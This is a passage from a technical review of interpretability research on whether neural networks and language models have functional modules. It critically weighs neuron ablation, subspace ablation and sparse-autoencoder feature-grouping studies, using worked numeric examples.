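Han and colleagues chose the four domains in advance from research on the human brain. They regard the separation of language from other abilities as well established, although Drijvers and colleagues argue that language is distributed throughout the brain. Han and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested many of their tasks in a brain scanner, so some assignments to domains are educated guesses. The clustering partly answers the worry that they imposed the domains, since the program sorted the tasks by itself. But they told it to produce four clusters, so the result shows that their domains make a good four-way division without showing that four is better than three or seven. Formal reasoning, for example, might divide further into arithmetic, logic and code.

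Tasks also don't share most of their important neurons, even within a domain. If two tasks have 1,500 top neurons each, the 12.9% overlap within domains means that they share about 343, or 23% of each set, and the 3.0% overlap across domains means that they share about 87, or 6%. Random sets of this size would share only one or two neurons, so tasks in different domains still share far more than chance predicts. A domain is therefore better described as a family of partly overlapping sets than as one set that all its tasks use. The large losses within domains suggest that the shared minority is important, but Han and colleagues didn't ablate the shared and unshared neurons separately.

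Domains also become less distinct as the sets get larger. When Han and colleagues took the top 5% of neurons instead of the top 0.1%, overlap was 14.1% within domains and 10.2% between them. In Qwen2.5-32B, ablating these larger sets lowered performance by 43.0 points within domains and 16.6 points between them. Han and colleagues conclude that the most specialized neurons rank highest, and add that some of the convergence in overlap is mathematically unavoidable with larger sets. Even so, a module with a clear border should stay selective until the set becomes larger than the module, and selectivity fell with every increase across the four sizes they tested.

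The size of the losses depends heavily on what replaces the ablated activations. In the main experiment, the replacements came from a problem with a different answer, so they pushed the model towards a mistake. Replacing them with each neuron's average or with zero comes closer to simply removing the neurons. These are the losses within each domain in Qwen2.5-32B, again with the top 0.1% of neurons:

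| Domain | Activations from the other problem | Average activations | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 points | 6.2 points | 8.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 points | 8.0 points | 6.2 points |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 points | 1.8 points | 3.7 points |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 points | 1.9 points | 1.5 points |

Han and colleagues prefer the first method because it keeps the activations within their normal range. They also note that all three methods do more damage within domains than between them. Both points are reasonable, but the methods test different things. The first shows that false information in these neurons can cause errors. The other two show that the model usually works without them, perhaps because other neurons carry the same information. For physical and social reasoning, this is fairly weak evidence of a module, if a module is a part whose removal impairs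 an ability.

Social reasoning is the weakest case. Ablating neurons from another social task lowered scores on social tasks by 7.9 points across the six models, while ablating neurons from other domains lowered them by 3.7 points. The difference is in the expected direction but was not statistically significant in either of Han and colleagues' two comparisons.

Han and colleagues' example of grammatical but wrong answers, and of correct but ungrammatical ones, comes from one model's answers to one question about a rubber band left in a hot car. They set the top 5% of neurons to zero so that the effects would be visible in a single answer. The example illustrates the dissociation well, but the 2,070 pairs of tasks are much better evidence.

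None of this shows that a domain's neurons form a structural module. The important neurons for all four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, although language also had many in the early layers. Han and colleagues didn't measure the connections between them or examine attention heads. Wang's map of connections between transformer components suggests one possible test, which is whether neurons in the same domain are more strongly connected to each other than equally important neurons in different domains are.

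The evidence for a functional division is strongest for language. Ablating the language neurons considerably reduced performance on other language tasks and had almost no effect on tasks in other domains, while ablating neurons from the other domains lowered language scores by only 0.4 points. The three kinds of reasoning also separated in these tests, but less completely.

### Other ways to choose the neurons

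In earlier work, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) applied the localizer method from brain imaging to language models. According to Han and colleagues, the method identified neurons selective for language, and ablation showed that language tasks depended on them, but results for reasoning were mixed. In 2026, AlKhamissi and colleagues found sets of neurons that responded to several kinds of reasoning, but didn't test whether the sets overlapped or whether the model depended on them.

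The results may be mixed because a localizer selects neurons by their activity, and a neuron can be active during reasoning without affecting the answer. Attribution patching selects neurons by their estimated effect on the answer, so it should miss fewer necessary neurons and include fewer irrelevant ones.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2026) compared circuits for formal language tasks, such as grammar and word meaning, with circuits for functional ones, such as reasoning and recalling facts, and found some separation between the two. Han and colleagues object that "functional" puts many different abilities into one category, so they divided reasoning into three domains. The studies therefore agree more about the division between language and other abilities than about divisions within reasoning. They aren't fully independent, because Han and colleagues took two of their eight language tasks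 from Hanna and colleagues.

All these studies begin with abilities that people have named. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, let a program look for the groups instead. They recorded how strongly each neuron in three Qwen2.5 models responded to a varied collection of texts. The program then divided both the neurons and the texts into K groups and paired each group of neurons with a group of texts. It moved one neuron or text at a time to whichever group gave the highest score:

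score = average activation within the pairs × balance

The second term is high when the pairs are similar in size. Yu and colleagues added it because the program otherwise tended to produce one huge group and many tiny ones. But the term makes some structures almost impossible to find. With two pairs, an even split gets a balance about 12.7 times as high as a split in which one pair has 90% of the neurons and 90% of the texts. The program would almost certainly miss a small specialized module beside a large general-purpose remainder, even if the model were organized that way.

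The analyst also sets K, and the program must put every neuron in exactly one group. Yu and colleagues describe this as a simplification that identifies each neuron's main function. It leaves out a lot, given what Han and colleagues found about shared neurons. Because the procedure doesn't allow overlap, the groups also can't show whether functions are separate.

Yu and colleagues show that each group of neurons responds much more strongly to its own texts than to the others. The program was built to maximize this difference, so the pattern needs a comparison with shuffled data. A better test used a simple classifier to identify the category of an unseen text from the average activity of each group. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the classifier was right about 82% of the time with 15 of the new groups and about 79% of the time with 15 groups from k-means, so a different division of the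 same neurons is almost as informative. The main experiments include no ablation, so labels such as "creative writing" describe only what the neurons respond to, not what the model needs them for.

Groups found in this way may also fail to recur in other models. In *FNF*, Liu, Ning and colleagues (2026) used independent component analysis, another method from brain imaging, to find 64 groups of coordinates that tended to be active together in each model. Some groups behaved almost identically in a model and its fine-tuned version, with correlations of about 0.95. Models of different sizes from the same family also matched well, but models from different families did not. Liu and colleagues propose using the groups as a fingerprint to detect copied models.

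Liu and colleagues' score is the highest of 4,096 correlations, one for each possible pair of groups, so a good match doesn't mean that all 64 groups recur. The lack of a match between families is also hard to interpret, because they used the outputs of whole transformer blocks, which are coordinates of the residual stream rather than MLP neurons. Those coordinates are arbitrary, so two models could represent the same information in the same way and still have no matching groups.

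## Modules as directions in activity space

Han and colleagues ranked neurons one by one, and Yu and colleagues put each neuron in a single group, so both could find only modules made of whole neurons. But functions can also occupy separate directions in activity space without having their own neurons, as the variables in the XOR example do.

### Two functions in two neurons

Suppose a layer has two neurons. Function A depends on a number a, which the layer stores along the direction (1, 1), and function B depends on a number b, stored along (1, −1):

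n₁ = a + b

n₂ = a − b

Later neurons can recover a as (n₁ + n₂)/2 and b as (n₁ − n₂)/2. To remove a direction, a researcher subtracts the part of the activity that lies along it. If a is 3 and b is 1, the possible lesions have these effects:

| Lesion | Activity (n₁, n₂) | a, as later neurons read it | b, as later neurons read it |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 2) | 3 | 1 |
| Silence neuron 1 | (0, 2) | 1 | −1 |
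| Silence neuron 2 | (4, 0) | 2 | 2 |
| Remove direction (1, 1) | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Remove direction (1, −1) | (3, 3) | 3 | 0 |

Both neurons have mixed selectivity, so silencing either one damages both functions, but removing one direction in activity space damages only one function. A stroke kills cells, so it could never reveal this double dissociation. In an artificial network, removing a direction is as easy as silencing a neuron.

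A module of this kind is intermediate in size only if one counts directions instead of neurons. A 15-dimensional subspace is a small part of a 256-dimensional activity space, even if all 256 neurons contribute to it.

### Clusters that depend on the activation function

In 2019, Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained recurrent networks with 256 neurons on 20 tasks from animal experiments, such as comparing two stimuli or remembering a direction. They measured how much each neuron's activity varied across the stimuli in each task. In their main network, neurons with similar profiles formed about 15 clusters. Silencing a cluster often impaired a family of related tasks. In one network, silencing one group of neurons ruined performance on a task that required attention to the first of two inputs, silencing another did the same for the second input, and silencing a third impaired all the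 decision tasks.

Yang and colleagues then trained 256 networks with different settings. The number of clusters depended mainly on the activation function, the nonlinear function inside each neuron. More than 80% of the networks with ReLU or softplus (a smooth version of ReLU) had more than five clusters. About 80% of those with tanh (which levels off at −1 and 1) or a non-negative version of it had only two, the minimum the clustering method could return. These networks had learned the same 20 tasks, evidently without specialized neurons. Yang and colleagues suggested studying networks without clusters through the activity of the whole population.

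In *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*, Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) took that approach with similar networks trained on 15 tasks. They looked for fixed points, which are patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. Several memory tasks used a ring of fixed points, with one place on the ring for each direction the network might have to remember. When the researchers gradually changed the input that specifies the task from one memory task to another, the ring shifted smoothly without breaking up, which suggests that both tasks used the same ring. They call such a recurring pattern a dynamical motif and describe it as a unit "intermediate between neuron and network".

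In a softplus network, clusters of neurons carried out the motifs. Silencing one cluster impaired only the tasks with a delayed response, because the remembered direction no longer reached the output. A network that had already learned the two motifs needed for a new task could reuse them, learning the task quickly by adjusting only the weights from that task's own input. Networks that lacked one of the motifs learned slowly or failed. These results are good evidence that the motifs are working parts, but their boundaries are less certain, because Driscoll and colleagues had to choose a cut-off for the clusters and silenced two neighbouring clusters together for some motifs.

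In tanh networks, similar tasks also produced similar activity, and the pattern of similarities matched that of other trained networks more closely than the patterns in untrained networks did. Driscoll and colleagues concluded that tanh networks have the same clusters, but "not aligned to unit axes", meaning that the clusters don't correspond to sets of neurons. But the lesions they reported were in a softplus network, so it remained unclear whether a lesion could disable one function in a tanh network and leave another intact.

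Some computations seem to need distinct groups of neurons. In 2022, Dubreuil, Valente and colleagues represented each neuron in a trained recurrent network as a point whose coordinates described its connections. They fitted one or more Gaussian clouds to the points and built new networks by drawing neurons at random from the clouds. A single cloud was enough for simple decisions and for remembering a quantity, but two were needed when a cue determined which of two signals the network had to judge, or when the network had to say whether two stimuli separated by a delay matched. On the cued task, single-cloud networks still did poorly when the researchers allowed more dimensions of activity and trained them further. Dubreuil and colleagues explain that the cue changes how strongly one population responds to its inputs, which requires some neurons to be more sensitive to the cue than others.

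Separate subspaces and distinct groups of neurons can also occur together. *Reusable modular architecture enables flexible cognitive operations* reports that cortical activity reused the same subspaces at different points in a task. The response profiles of neurons in the medial prefrontal and posterior parietal cortex were also distributed differently from a single random cloud. This result is weaker than finding separate clusters, but it counts against a purely random mixture.

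### Three kinds of map

Saha, Bergen and Khosla (2026), in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*, tested whether removing directions from tanh networks has the selective effects that removing neurons lacks. A map Q converts a layer's activity h into new coordinates, which fall into three blocks:

z = Qh = (z_A, z_B, z_rest)

The first two blocks are for functions A and B, and the third holds everything else. To disable A, the researchers set its block to zero, converted the result back with Q⁻¹ and let the network continue. They used three families of maps, each of which includes the previous one:

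- A permutation only reorders the neurons, so each block is a set of neurons.
- An orthogonal map rotates the space, so the blocks can be any directions at right angles to one another. A rotation by 45 degrees separates the functions in the two-neuron example.
- An invertible linear map can also stretch and skew the space, so the directions can meet at other angles. Saha and colleagues limit its condition number, which is the ratio of its greatest stretch to its smallest. For a rotation, this ratio is 1.

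A rotation is not enough when a layer stores numbers along directions that are not at right angles. Suppose the layer in the two-neuron example instead stores a along (1, 0) and b along (1, 1), so n₁ = a + b and n₂ = b. If a is 3 and b is 1, the activity is (4, 1). The linear map z = (n₁ − n₂, n₂), which has a condition number of about 2.6, gives (3, 1), with one coordinate for each number. Setting the first coordinate to zero and converting back gives (1, 1), which preserves b, and setting the second to zero gives (3, 0), which preserves a. No rotation can do both, because rotated axes stay at right angles and these two directions are 45 degrees apart.

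For the recurrent networks, Saha and colleagues trained each map together with two linear readouts, f_A and f_B:

loss = error of f_A(z_A) on task A + error of f_B(z_B) on task B + λ × penalty

The penalty keeps the map within its family, and λ sets the penalty's strength. This loss makes each block contain enough information for its own task, but it doesn't directly require the block to exclude information about the other task. To partly address this, the researchers estimated how well the current map separated the tasks after every 100 rounds of training, and kept the map with the best estimate. They then removed each block during 500 new trials per task and measured accuracy.

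They summarized the results with a double dissociation index:

DDI = max[min(S₁, S₂) − max(C₁, C₂), 0]

S₁ and S₂ are the intended drops in accuracy on the two tasks, and C₁ and C₂ are the collateral drops. The index is therefore the smaller intended drop minus the larger collateral one, or zero if the result would be negative. In one experiment, networks received noisy evidence about motion and colour, and a cue indicated which to report. Intact accuracy was 87.2% for both. Removing the motion block reduced accuracy to 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Removing the colour block reduced it to 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion:

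DDI = min(0.364, 0.314) − max(0.036, 0.026) = 0.278

The task has two possible answers, so a network that only guessed would still score 50%, and the index would normally not exceed about 0.37.

### Results in recurrent networks

Saha and colleagues' main comparison used networks trained on 11 of the kinds of task that Yang and colleagues had used. They chose two tasks with no computation in common. In one, called Anti, the network had to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus. In the other, called DM1, it had to report the stronger of two stimuli. For each neuron, they compared the variance of its activity in the two tasks, V_A and V_B:

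(V_A − V_B) / (V_A + V_B)

They counted a neuron as specialized if this value was above 0.5 or below −0.5, which means that its activity varied more than three times as much in one task as in the other. By this measure, 74% of neurons were specialized in softplus networks, compared with 30% in tanh networks. The double dissociation index shows a much larger contrast:

| How the blocks were chosen | Softplus | Tanh |
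|---|---|---|
| Neurons ranked by the variance measure | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Learned permutation of neurons | Between 0.59 and 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Linear map | 0.70 | 0.47 |

An answer counted as correct if it was within 36 degrees of the target, so a network answering in random directions would be right 20% of the time. Intact accuracy was above 95%, so random answering would limit the index to about 0.8. A value of 0.73 is therefore close to a complete separation, while 0.47 is a clear but partial one. In the tanh networks, removing the chosen neurons caused too much collateral damage to show any dissociation, but removing directions mostly avoided that damage. These results support Driscoll and colleagues' conclusion about tanh networks by adding the lesions that had been missing.

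The index was much lower for related tasks. DM1 was paired with a version that had a delay between the stimuli, and with another in which the network had to ignore a second set of stimuli. Even with the best linear map, the index was at most 0.052. Tasks that share a computation should be hard to separate, so these low values are reassuring. However, the index also gives zero for a one-way dissociation. For example, if removing a memory subspace impaired only the delayed task, while removing the comparison subspace impaired both, the network would have two distinct parts but the index could still be zero.

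In the experiment with motion and colour, only the linear map worked. Permutations and rotations gave an index near zero in all ten networks, at every block size. Each of Saha and colleagues' blocks had at most 50 of the 256 neurons, so their test could have missed larger populations. Their result therefore may not conflict with Dubreuil and colleagues' finding that such a task needs two populations of neurons.

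These networks also show that a network can contain information it doesn't need. Saha and colleagues found the single direction that best predicted the strength of the motion evidence, and it accounted for 77% of the variance. Yet removing that direction changed accuracy by less than 0.5%. Removal had its full effect only when the linear map found a block of about 15 directions. Removing the remaining directions, which formed a third block, reduced accuracy on both motion and colour by about 15 points.

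### Content and style, syntax and meaning

Saha and colleagues applied the same three families of maps to existing vision and language models, but with another training objective. For each photograph, they had one image of the same scene in a different artistic style and one of a different scene in the same style. The loss for the content block was the average over many images of:

−log[exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(sⱼ/τ)]

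Here s⁺ is the similarity, within the content block, between an image and the other version of its scene. The sⱼ are its similarities to the comparison images, and τ controls how much small differences matter. Minimizing the loss brings versions of the same scene together. A corresponding loss for the style block does the same for images in the same style. For language models, the researchers paired each sentence with a paraphrase and with a sentence that had the same grammatical pattern but different content.

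The researchers tested the blocks by retrieval. Each test image had exactly 99 others with the same content and 99 others in the same style. The researchers took an image's 99 nearest neighbours in each block and counted how many matched its content and how many matched its style. In the table below, the style ratio is the number of style matches in the style block divided by the number in the content block, and the content ratio is the number of content matches in the content block divided by the number in the style block. A ratio of 1 means no separation. For sentences, each score is the intended block's accuracy minus the other block's, divided by the intended block's accuracy, so 0 means no separation and 1 is the maximum. Swin-Base is a vision transformer, and GPT-2 XL is a language model with 1.5 billion parameters.

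| Map | Style ratio, Swin-Base | Content ratio, Swin-Base | Syntax score, GPT-2 XL | Meaning score, GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Rotation | 7.2 | 2.6 | 0.85 | 0.48 |
| Linear map | 16.1 | 5.3 | 0.95 | 0.79 |

Most of the other vision models showed the same order, but ResNets showed little separation with any map. The blocks also predicted activity in brain scans of people looking at photographs. The style block was the better predictor for early visual areas, and the content block was better for higher visual areas.

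None of these results comes from ablation. In their abstract, Saha and colleagues say that content and style, and syntax and semantics, dissociate "under subspace ablation", but they didn't remove either block from a vision or language model and measure what the model could no longer do. They later acknowledge that such behavioural tests are still needed. The retrieval results show that a linear map can sort two kinds of information into separate blocks, but not that the model uses the blocks separately. In the recurrent networks, one direction predicted motion well but hardly affected the answers, and the same could be true of a style block.

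The comparison with single neurons is also weaker here because, in a transformer, the representations Saha and colleagues used are coordinates of the residual stream, not activations of MLP neurons. Those coordinates are largely arbitrary, so it is unsurprising that reordering them revealed no modules. The result therefore doesn't count against Han and colleagues' evidence for sets of MLP neurons.

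A block could also do well on the sentence test by responding mainly to words the sentences share, without representing much grammar. Saha and colleagues point out that paraphrases often share words, which makes meaning easier to match. They consider the syntax result more striking because sentences with the same pattern rarely had the same word in the same position. But several of their example sentences share "through", "their" and "when", and they averaged each model's activity over all the tokens in a sentence, so shared words could affect the result even in different positions.

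### How much the map contributes

In all these experiments, the researchers trained the map to separate two functions they had already chosen. A linear map for 256 neurons has 65,536 adjustable numbers, so it might be flexible enough to create a separation that the network doesn't have.

Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In the ten motion and colour networks, the learned maps had an average index of 0.261, compared with 0.0009 for random linear maps with the same amounts of stretching and 0.010 for maps trained on shuffled answers. None of the 100 random maps for each network matched its learned map. Training on shuffled content and style labels gave ratios close to 1. The method also failed to separate the exact content of a digit image from the digit's identity, as it should, since the content determines the identity.

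These controls show that flexibility alone doesn't produce a dissociation. They are less informative about whether the separated functions are natural parts of the network, because shuffled answers have no consistent relation to the activity and no map could have learned to predict them on new trials. A harder control would use two arbitrary properties that the activity does contain.

The limit on stretching is another partial safeguard. Some of the linear maps for Swin-Base had condition numbers around 10,000. In two dimensions, a map like that can separate two directions that are only about a hundredth of a degree apart. Most people would hesitate to call such directions separate, because a slight disturbance along one could easily be mistaken for a change in the other. Saha and colleagues found good separation across a wide range of condition numbers, so the result doesn't depend on these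 extreme maps. A stricter limit would still make it easier to interpret.

Even a successful intervention can be misleading. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, studied experiments that change a model's activity along one direction v. If p₁ and p₂ are the positions of two activities h₁ and h₂ along v, the experiment changes h₂ to:

h₂ + (p₁ − p₂)v

Even if the output changes as expected, v may not represent the property that differs between the two inputs. It may combine a disconnected direction, along which activity differs between the inputs but has no effect on the output, with a dormant direction, along which activity is the same for both inputs but could affect the output if it changed.

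A layer with two neurons shows the problem. The rest of the network ignores neuron 1, and neuron 2 adds its activation to the output. Suppose the first input produces the activity (2, 0) and the second produces (0, 0). The layer contributes 0 for both inputs, so any difference in the model's answer must come from elsewhere. If v points along (1, 1), the experiment changes the second activity from (0, 0) to (1, 1), and the layer now contributes 1. The direction seems to carry the property, although neuron 1 has no effect on the output and neuron 2 was inactive for both inputs.

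Removing the direction can be equally misleading. Subtracting the part of (2, 0) that lies along (1, 1) leaves (1, −1), so the layer's contribution changes from 0 to −1. Testing on new trials wouldn't reveal the error, because the same thing would happen there. Removing each neuron's activation separately would reveal it, because the contribution stays at 0 in both cases.

Makelov and colleagues found this problem in a language model that had to identify the indirect object of a sentence. A direction in one MLP layer appeared to encode the positions of the names, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing to the task. They argue that such directions should be common in MLP layers. If a layer has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, at least three quarters of the layer's dimensions are disconnected from the stream. They also found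 a direction for the same information that passed further tests of how the model used it, and they conclude that experiments on subspaces can work but need evidence from such tests. Disconnected directions should be less common in a recurrent network, because its neurons feed back into one another, but Saha and colleagues' ablations alone can't rule them out.

Tests like those of Méloux and colleagues use a map to match a network's activity to the steps of an algorithm. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that, under reasonable assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. If every input produces different activity, the map can identify the input and look up whatever values the algorithm requires. A match found with an unrestricted map is therefore no evidence that the network implements the algorithm, because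 the map itself can do the computation.

Saha and colleagues' maps are linear, so this proof doesn't apply to them directly. But using linear maps is an assumption about how networks store information. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) cites small recurrent networks with clearly non-linear representations, but adds that nobody had found a non-linear representation of a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. A linear map is therefore a reasonable starting point for such models. If it fails, the functions might still be separate in some non-linear way, but Sutter and colleagues argue that there is no principled way to decide how complicated a map can be when looking for them.

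Repeating the search in untrained networks, a control Saha and colleagues didn't include, would strengthen the case for subspace modules. Retrieval might partly succeed in those networks too, as sentiment prediction did in a language model with random weights. An untrained recurrent network can't perform the tasks, but researchers could train only its output weights and then look for the same dissociations.

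The other control is to try arbitrary pairs, such as DM1 with the stronger stimulus on the left and DM1 with it on the right. Tanner and colleagues found groups of neurons that produced a double dissociation between two answers to the same question. If a linear map separated left from right as sharply as it separated Anti from DM1, a high index would show only that the two sets of trials used different activity, not that the network had a module for each ability. Saha and colleagues report results for three of the 55 possible pairs of their 11 tasks.

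## Groups of learned features as units

Saha and colleagues trained their maps to separate two functions they had chosen in advance. Researchers can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing functions first. It represents a layer's activity as a sum of a few features from a learned dictionary. The dictionary may contain tens of thousands of features, and researchers can then ask whether they form larger groups.

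### Lobes in a dictionary

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) looked for such groups in a dictionary of about 16,000 features for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. They ran the model on 50,000 documents and divided the text into blocks of 256 tokens, at most four per document. They counted two features as co-occurring if both were active somewhere in the same block, even if never on the same token. They used long blocks because they wanted to find features that belong to the same kind of document.

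A simple count of shared blocks would be misleading, because two very common features share many blocks by chance. The phi coefficient corrects for this:

φ = (m₁₁m₀₀ − m₁₀m₀₁) / √(a₁a₀b₁b₀)

Here m₁₁ is the number of blocks with both features, m₀₀ the number with neither, and m₁₀ and m₀₁ the numbers with only the first or only the second. The first feature is present in a₁ blocks and absent from a₀, and b₁ and b₀ are the same counts for the second. The result is 1 if the features always appear together and 0 if they are independent. Here are three invented pairs in 1,000 blocks:

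| Pair of features | Both | First only | Second only | Neither | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions and square brackets | 60 | 40 | 40 | 860 | 0.56 |
| Commas and the word "the" | 810 | 90 | 90 | 10 | 0 |
| Python functions and chat greetings | 0 | 100 | 100 | 800 | −0.11 |

The second pair shares far more blocks than the first, but 810 is the number expected by chance for two features that are each present in 90% of blocks.

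Li and colleagues then used spectral clustering to group the features by φ into what they call lobes. With two lobes, one was active mainly in code and mathematics and the other in English prose. With three, the prose lobe split into one for short messages and dialogue and another for scientific papers.

The clustering hadn't used the features' directions, so the researchers could test whether features in the same lobe also point in similar directions. They clustered the features again, this time by the angles between their directions, and measured how well the two sets of clusters matched. The match was 954 standard deviations better than with shuffled labels. They also trained a simple classifier to predict a feature's lobe from its direction and tested it on features left out of its training. It did 74 standard deviations better than a classifier given random directions.

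### What the null models leave open

These comparisons rule out luck and a classifier flexible enough to predict the lobes from any set of directions. But the number of standard deviations depends on the number of features as well as the quality of the match. Suppose two methods each split 16,000 features into equal halves and agree on 64% of them, when chance would give 50%. Their adjusted mutual information, the measure that Li and colleagues used, would be about 0.06 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. That loose match would still be roughly 900 standard deviations above the average for shuffled labels.

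The comparisons also don't test whether there is a gap between lobes. Features might vary gradually from those found only in code to those found only in conversation, with their directions changing gradually as well. A program set to make two groups would then cut both sequences near the middle, and the groups would match well even though the border was arbitrary. Hubel and Wiesel's orientation sequences had the same problem. The analyst chooses the number of lobes, so a better test of whether lobes exist would compare the features with a null model that has no clusters, like the smooth cloud of points that Posani and colleagues used for mouse neurons.

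Another problem is that a feature's direction is related to when the feature is active. The autoencoder rebuilds the layer's activity by adding up the directions of the active features, so training tends to make a feature active when the layer's activity points partly in its direction. Features with similar directions therefore tend to be active in similar text. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, measured this relation between two dictionaries for GPT-2 small. Among pairs of features whose directions had a cosine above 0.5, similarity of direction accounted for 87% of the variation in similarity of activity. Most pairs in a lobe of thousands are probably less similar than that, so the relation may explain only part of the match.

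A stricter null model already exists. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for the same layer of Gemma-2-2B with the features' directions frozen at random values, so the only thing training could change was when each feature was active. A feature whose random direction points partly towards whatever distinguishes code would be active more often in code. The random directions in Li and colleagues' test had no such relation to when features were active. If lobes in a frozen dictionary matched its directions as well as they do in an ordinary one, the match would be a by-product of how autoencoders work.

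### The features underneath

A lobe is a group of features, so it matters whether the features are genuine parts of the model. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is complete, unique and atomic (no unit can be divided further). To test whether features meet this standard, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some, such as a feature for the phrase "make sure", made the rebuilt activity more accurate because the smaller dictionaries lacked them, which showed that those dictionaries were incomplete. Others made it less accurate because they duplicated what was already there.

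To test whether features can be broken into smaller parts, Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features. It described each feature as a sum of about four out of 2,304 "meta-features". The feature for Albert Einstein, for example, split into meta-features that included science, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. A language model given only descriptions of a feature's meta-features picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the meta-features explained only 55% of the variance in the directions.

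Leask and colleagues say the pressure to use few features at a time produces features that combine several properties. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six features needs two to represent a blue square, "blue" and "square". A dictionary with nine can have a separate feature for each combination, so it needs only one. If the colour and shape directions are all at right angles and equally strong, the features for "blue square" and "blue circle" have a cosine similarity of 0.5, because both contain blue.

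The same process could produce lobes. If every token in a program carries a direction meaning "this is code", the dictionary may include that direction in its features for brackets, loops and function names. These features would then point partly the same way and be active in the same documents. The lobe would reflect a single real direction in the model rather than a part made of thousands of features.

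The features a dictionary learns also depend on the random starting values used in training. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries on the same data in the same order and changed only these values. They paired features across two dictionaries and counted a pair as shared if the weights that activate the features and the weights that reconstruct the activity each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 42% of features were shared between dictionaries of about 32,000 features for a layer of Pythia-160M, and 30% between dictionaries of about 131,000 for a layer of Llama 3 8B. When they compared nine dictionaries for the smaller model, about 35% of the features in a typical dictionary had no counterpart in the other eight.

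Paulo and Belrose confirm that an older autoencoder design is more stable. Earlier studies had found more than 90% of features shared between smaller dictionaries of that design. Longer training also increased the overlap, while larger dictionaries reduced it. Li and colleagues' lobes come from a dictionary in Gemma Scope, a public collection. Its developers told Paulo and Belrose that every dictionary in the collection had started from the same random seed, so finding similar lobes in the others wouldn't show that lobes survive a change of seed.

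Many of the features that appeared in only one dictionary had clear meanings, but this is weak evidence that each dictionary had found a different part of the network's actual structure. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with randomized weights. A language model wrote a description of each sampled feature and then used it to judge where the feature was active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, these descriptions worked about as well for random networks as for trained ones.

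However, features in random networks stayed tied to one or a few tokens, while those in trained networks covered more varied tokens in later layers. Heap and colleagues conclude that good descriptions aren't enough to show that a feature reflects learned computation, but they explicitly don't conclude that the features of trained models are meaningless. The same caution applies to labels for lobes. Even a random network responds differently to a Python keyword and a greeting, and these words occur in different documents, so clustering by co-occurrence could produce a "code lobe" in an untrained network. Running the full comparison with directions on a randomized Gemma would show how much of the match comes from training.

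In 2026, Korznikov and colleagues extended these doubts to other standard tests. Their dictionaries with random parts scored 0.87 on the quality of descriptions, while fully trained ones scored 0.90. On a test that uses features to edit a model's knowledge, the scores were 0.73 and 0.72, respectively. In artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, three of four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, mostly the most common ones, and the fourth recovered 43%. A cluster of features from such a dictionary could leave out most of the rare features that belong in it.

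### Stable groups of unstable features

A group of features can be stable across training runs even if its members are not. Suppose a layer represents some quantity as a position on a circle. A dictionary can reconstruct every point on the circle from positive amounts of three directions, such as 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Another training run might produce 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Every feature is 60 degrees from its nearest counterpart, a cosine of 0.5, so the two runs share no features by the 0.7 standard. Yet both sets span the same plane and can represent the same points.

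In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) produced this effect in artificial data with 80 features in general directions and 20 confined to one plane. Autoencoders started from different seeds recovered the 80 almost every time, but a typical feature in the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs.

They built these data to test an explanation for what they had already found in a real model. They had trained 96 dictionaries of 16,384 features on layer 7 of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other dictionaries, while about 10% reappeared in at most 5%. But the main directions spanned by the unstable features in one dictionary also accounted well for the unstable features in the others. This is good evidence that a subspace can recur even when the individual features in it don't.

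But this group is all the unstable features together, and it doesn't look much like a working part. Many of its features respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, and removing them changed the model's predictions much less than removing stable features did. The group is also large, with features effectively spread over 59 to 65% of the layer's dimensions. A random subspace of that size would contain about 60% of the squared length of a typical direction, so some overlap between runs is unavoidable.

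Researchers could test lobes in the same way by clustering the features in each of the 96 dictionaries separately and comparing the clusters by the blocks of text in which they are active. The individual features wouldn't have to match. This test could be more informative than descriptions. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features collapsed, but automatic descriptions could still score well.

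### Groups made for one prompt or one book

An attribution graph shows how features lead to a model's answer on one prompt. Other researchers merge some of these features into supernodes, such as the "Texas" group described earlier, to make the model's behaviour easier to follow.

Researchers have tested the effects of supernodes, which gives them one advantage over lobes. Suppressing the features for the intermediate state or country made the right answer less probable in the 100 questions described earlier. But deciding which features belong in a supernode is still a matter of judgement, since adding or leaving out a few weak ones would probably change the result little. Features grouped for one prompt also may not act together on another. For a question about the states that border Mexico, for example, the "Texas" features might belong with those for Arizona.

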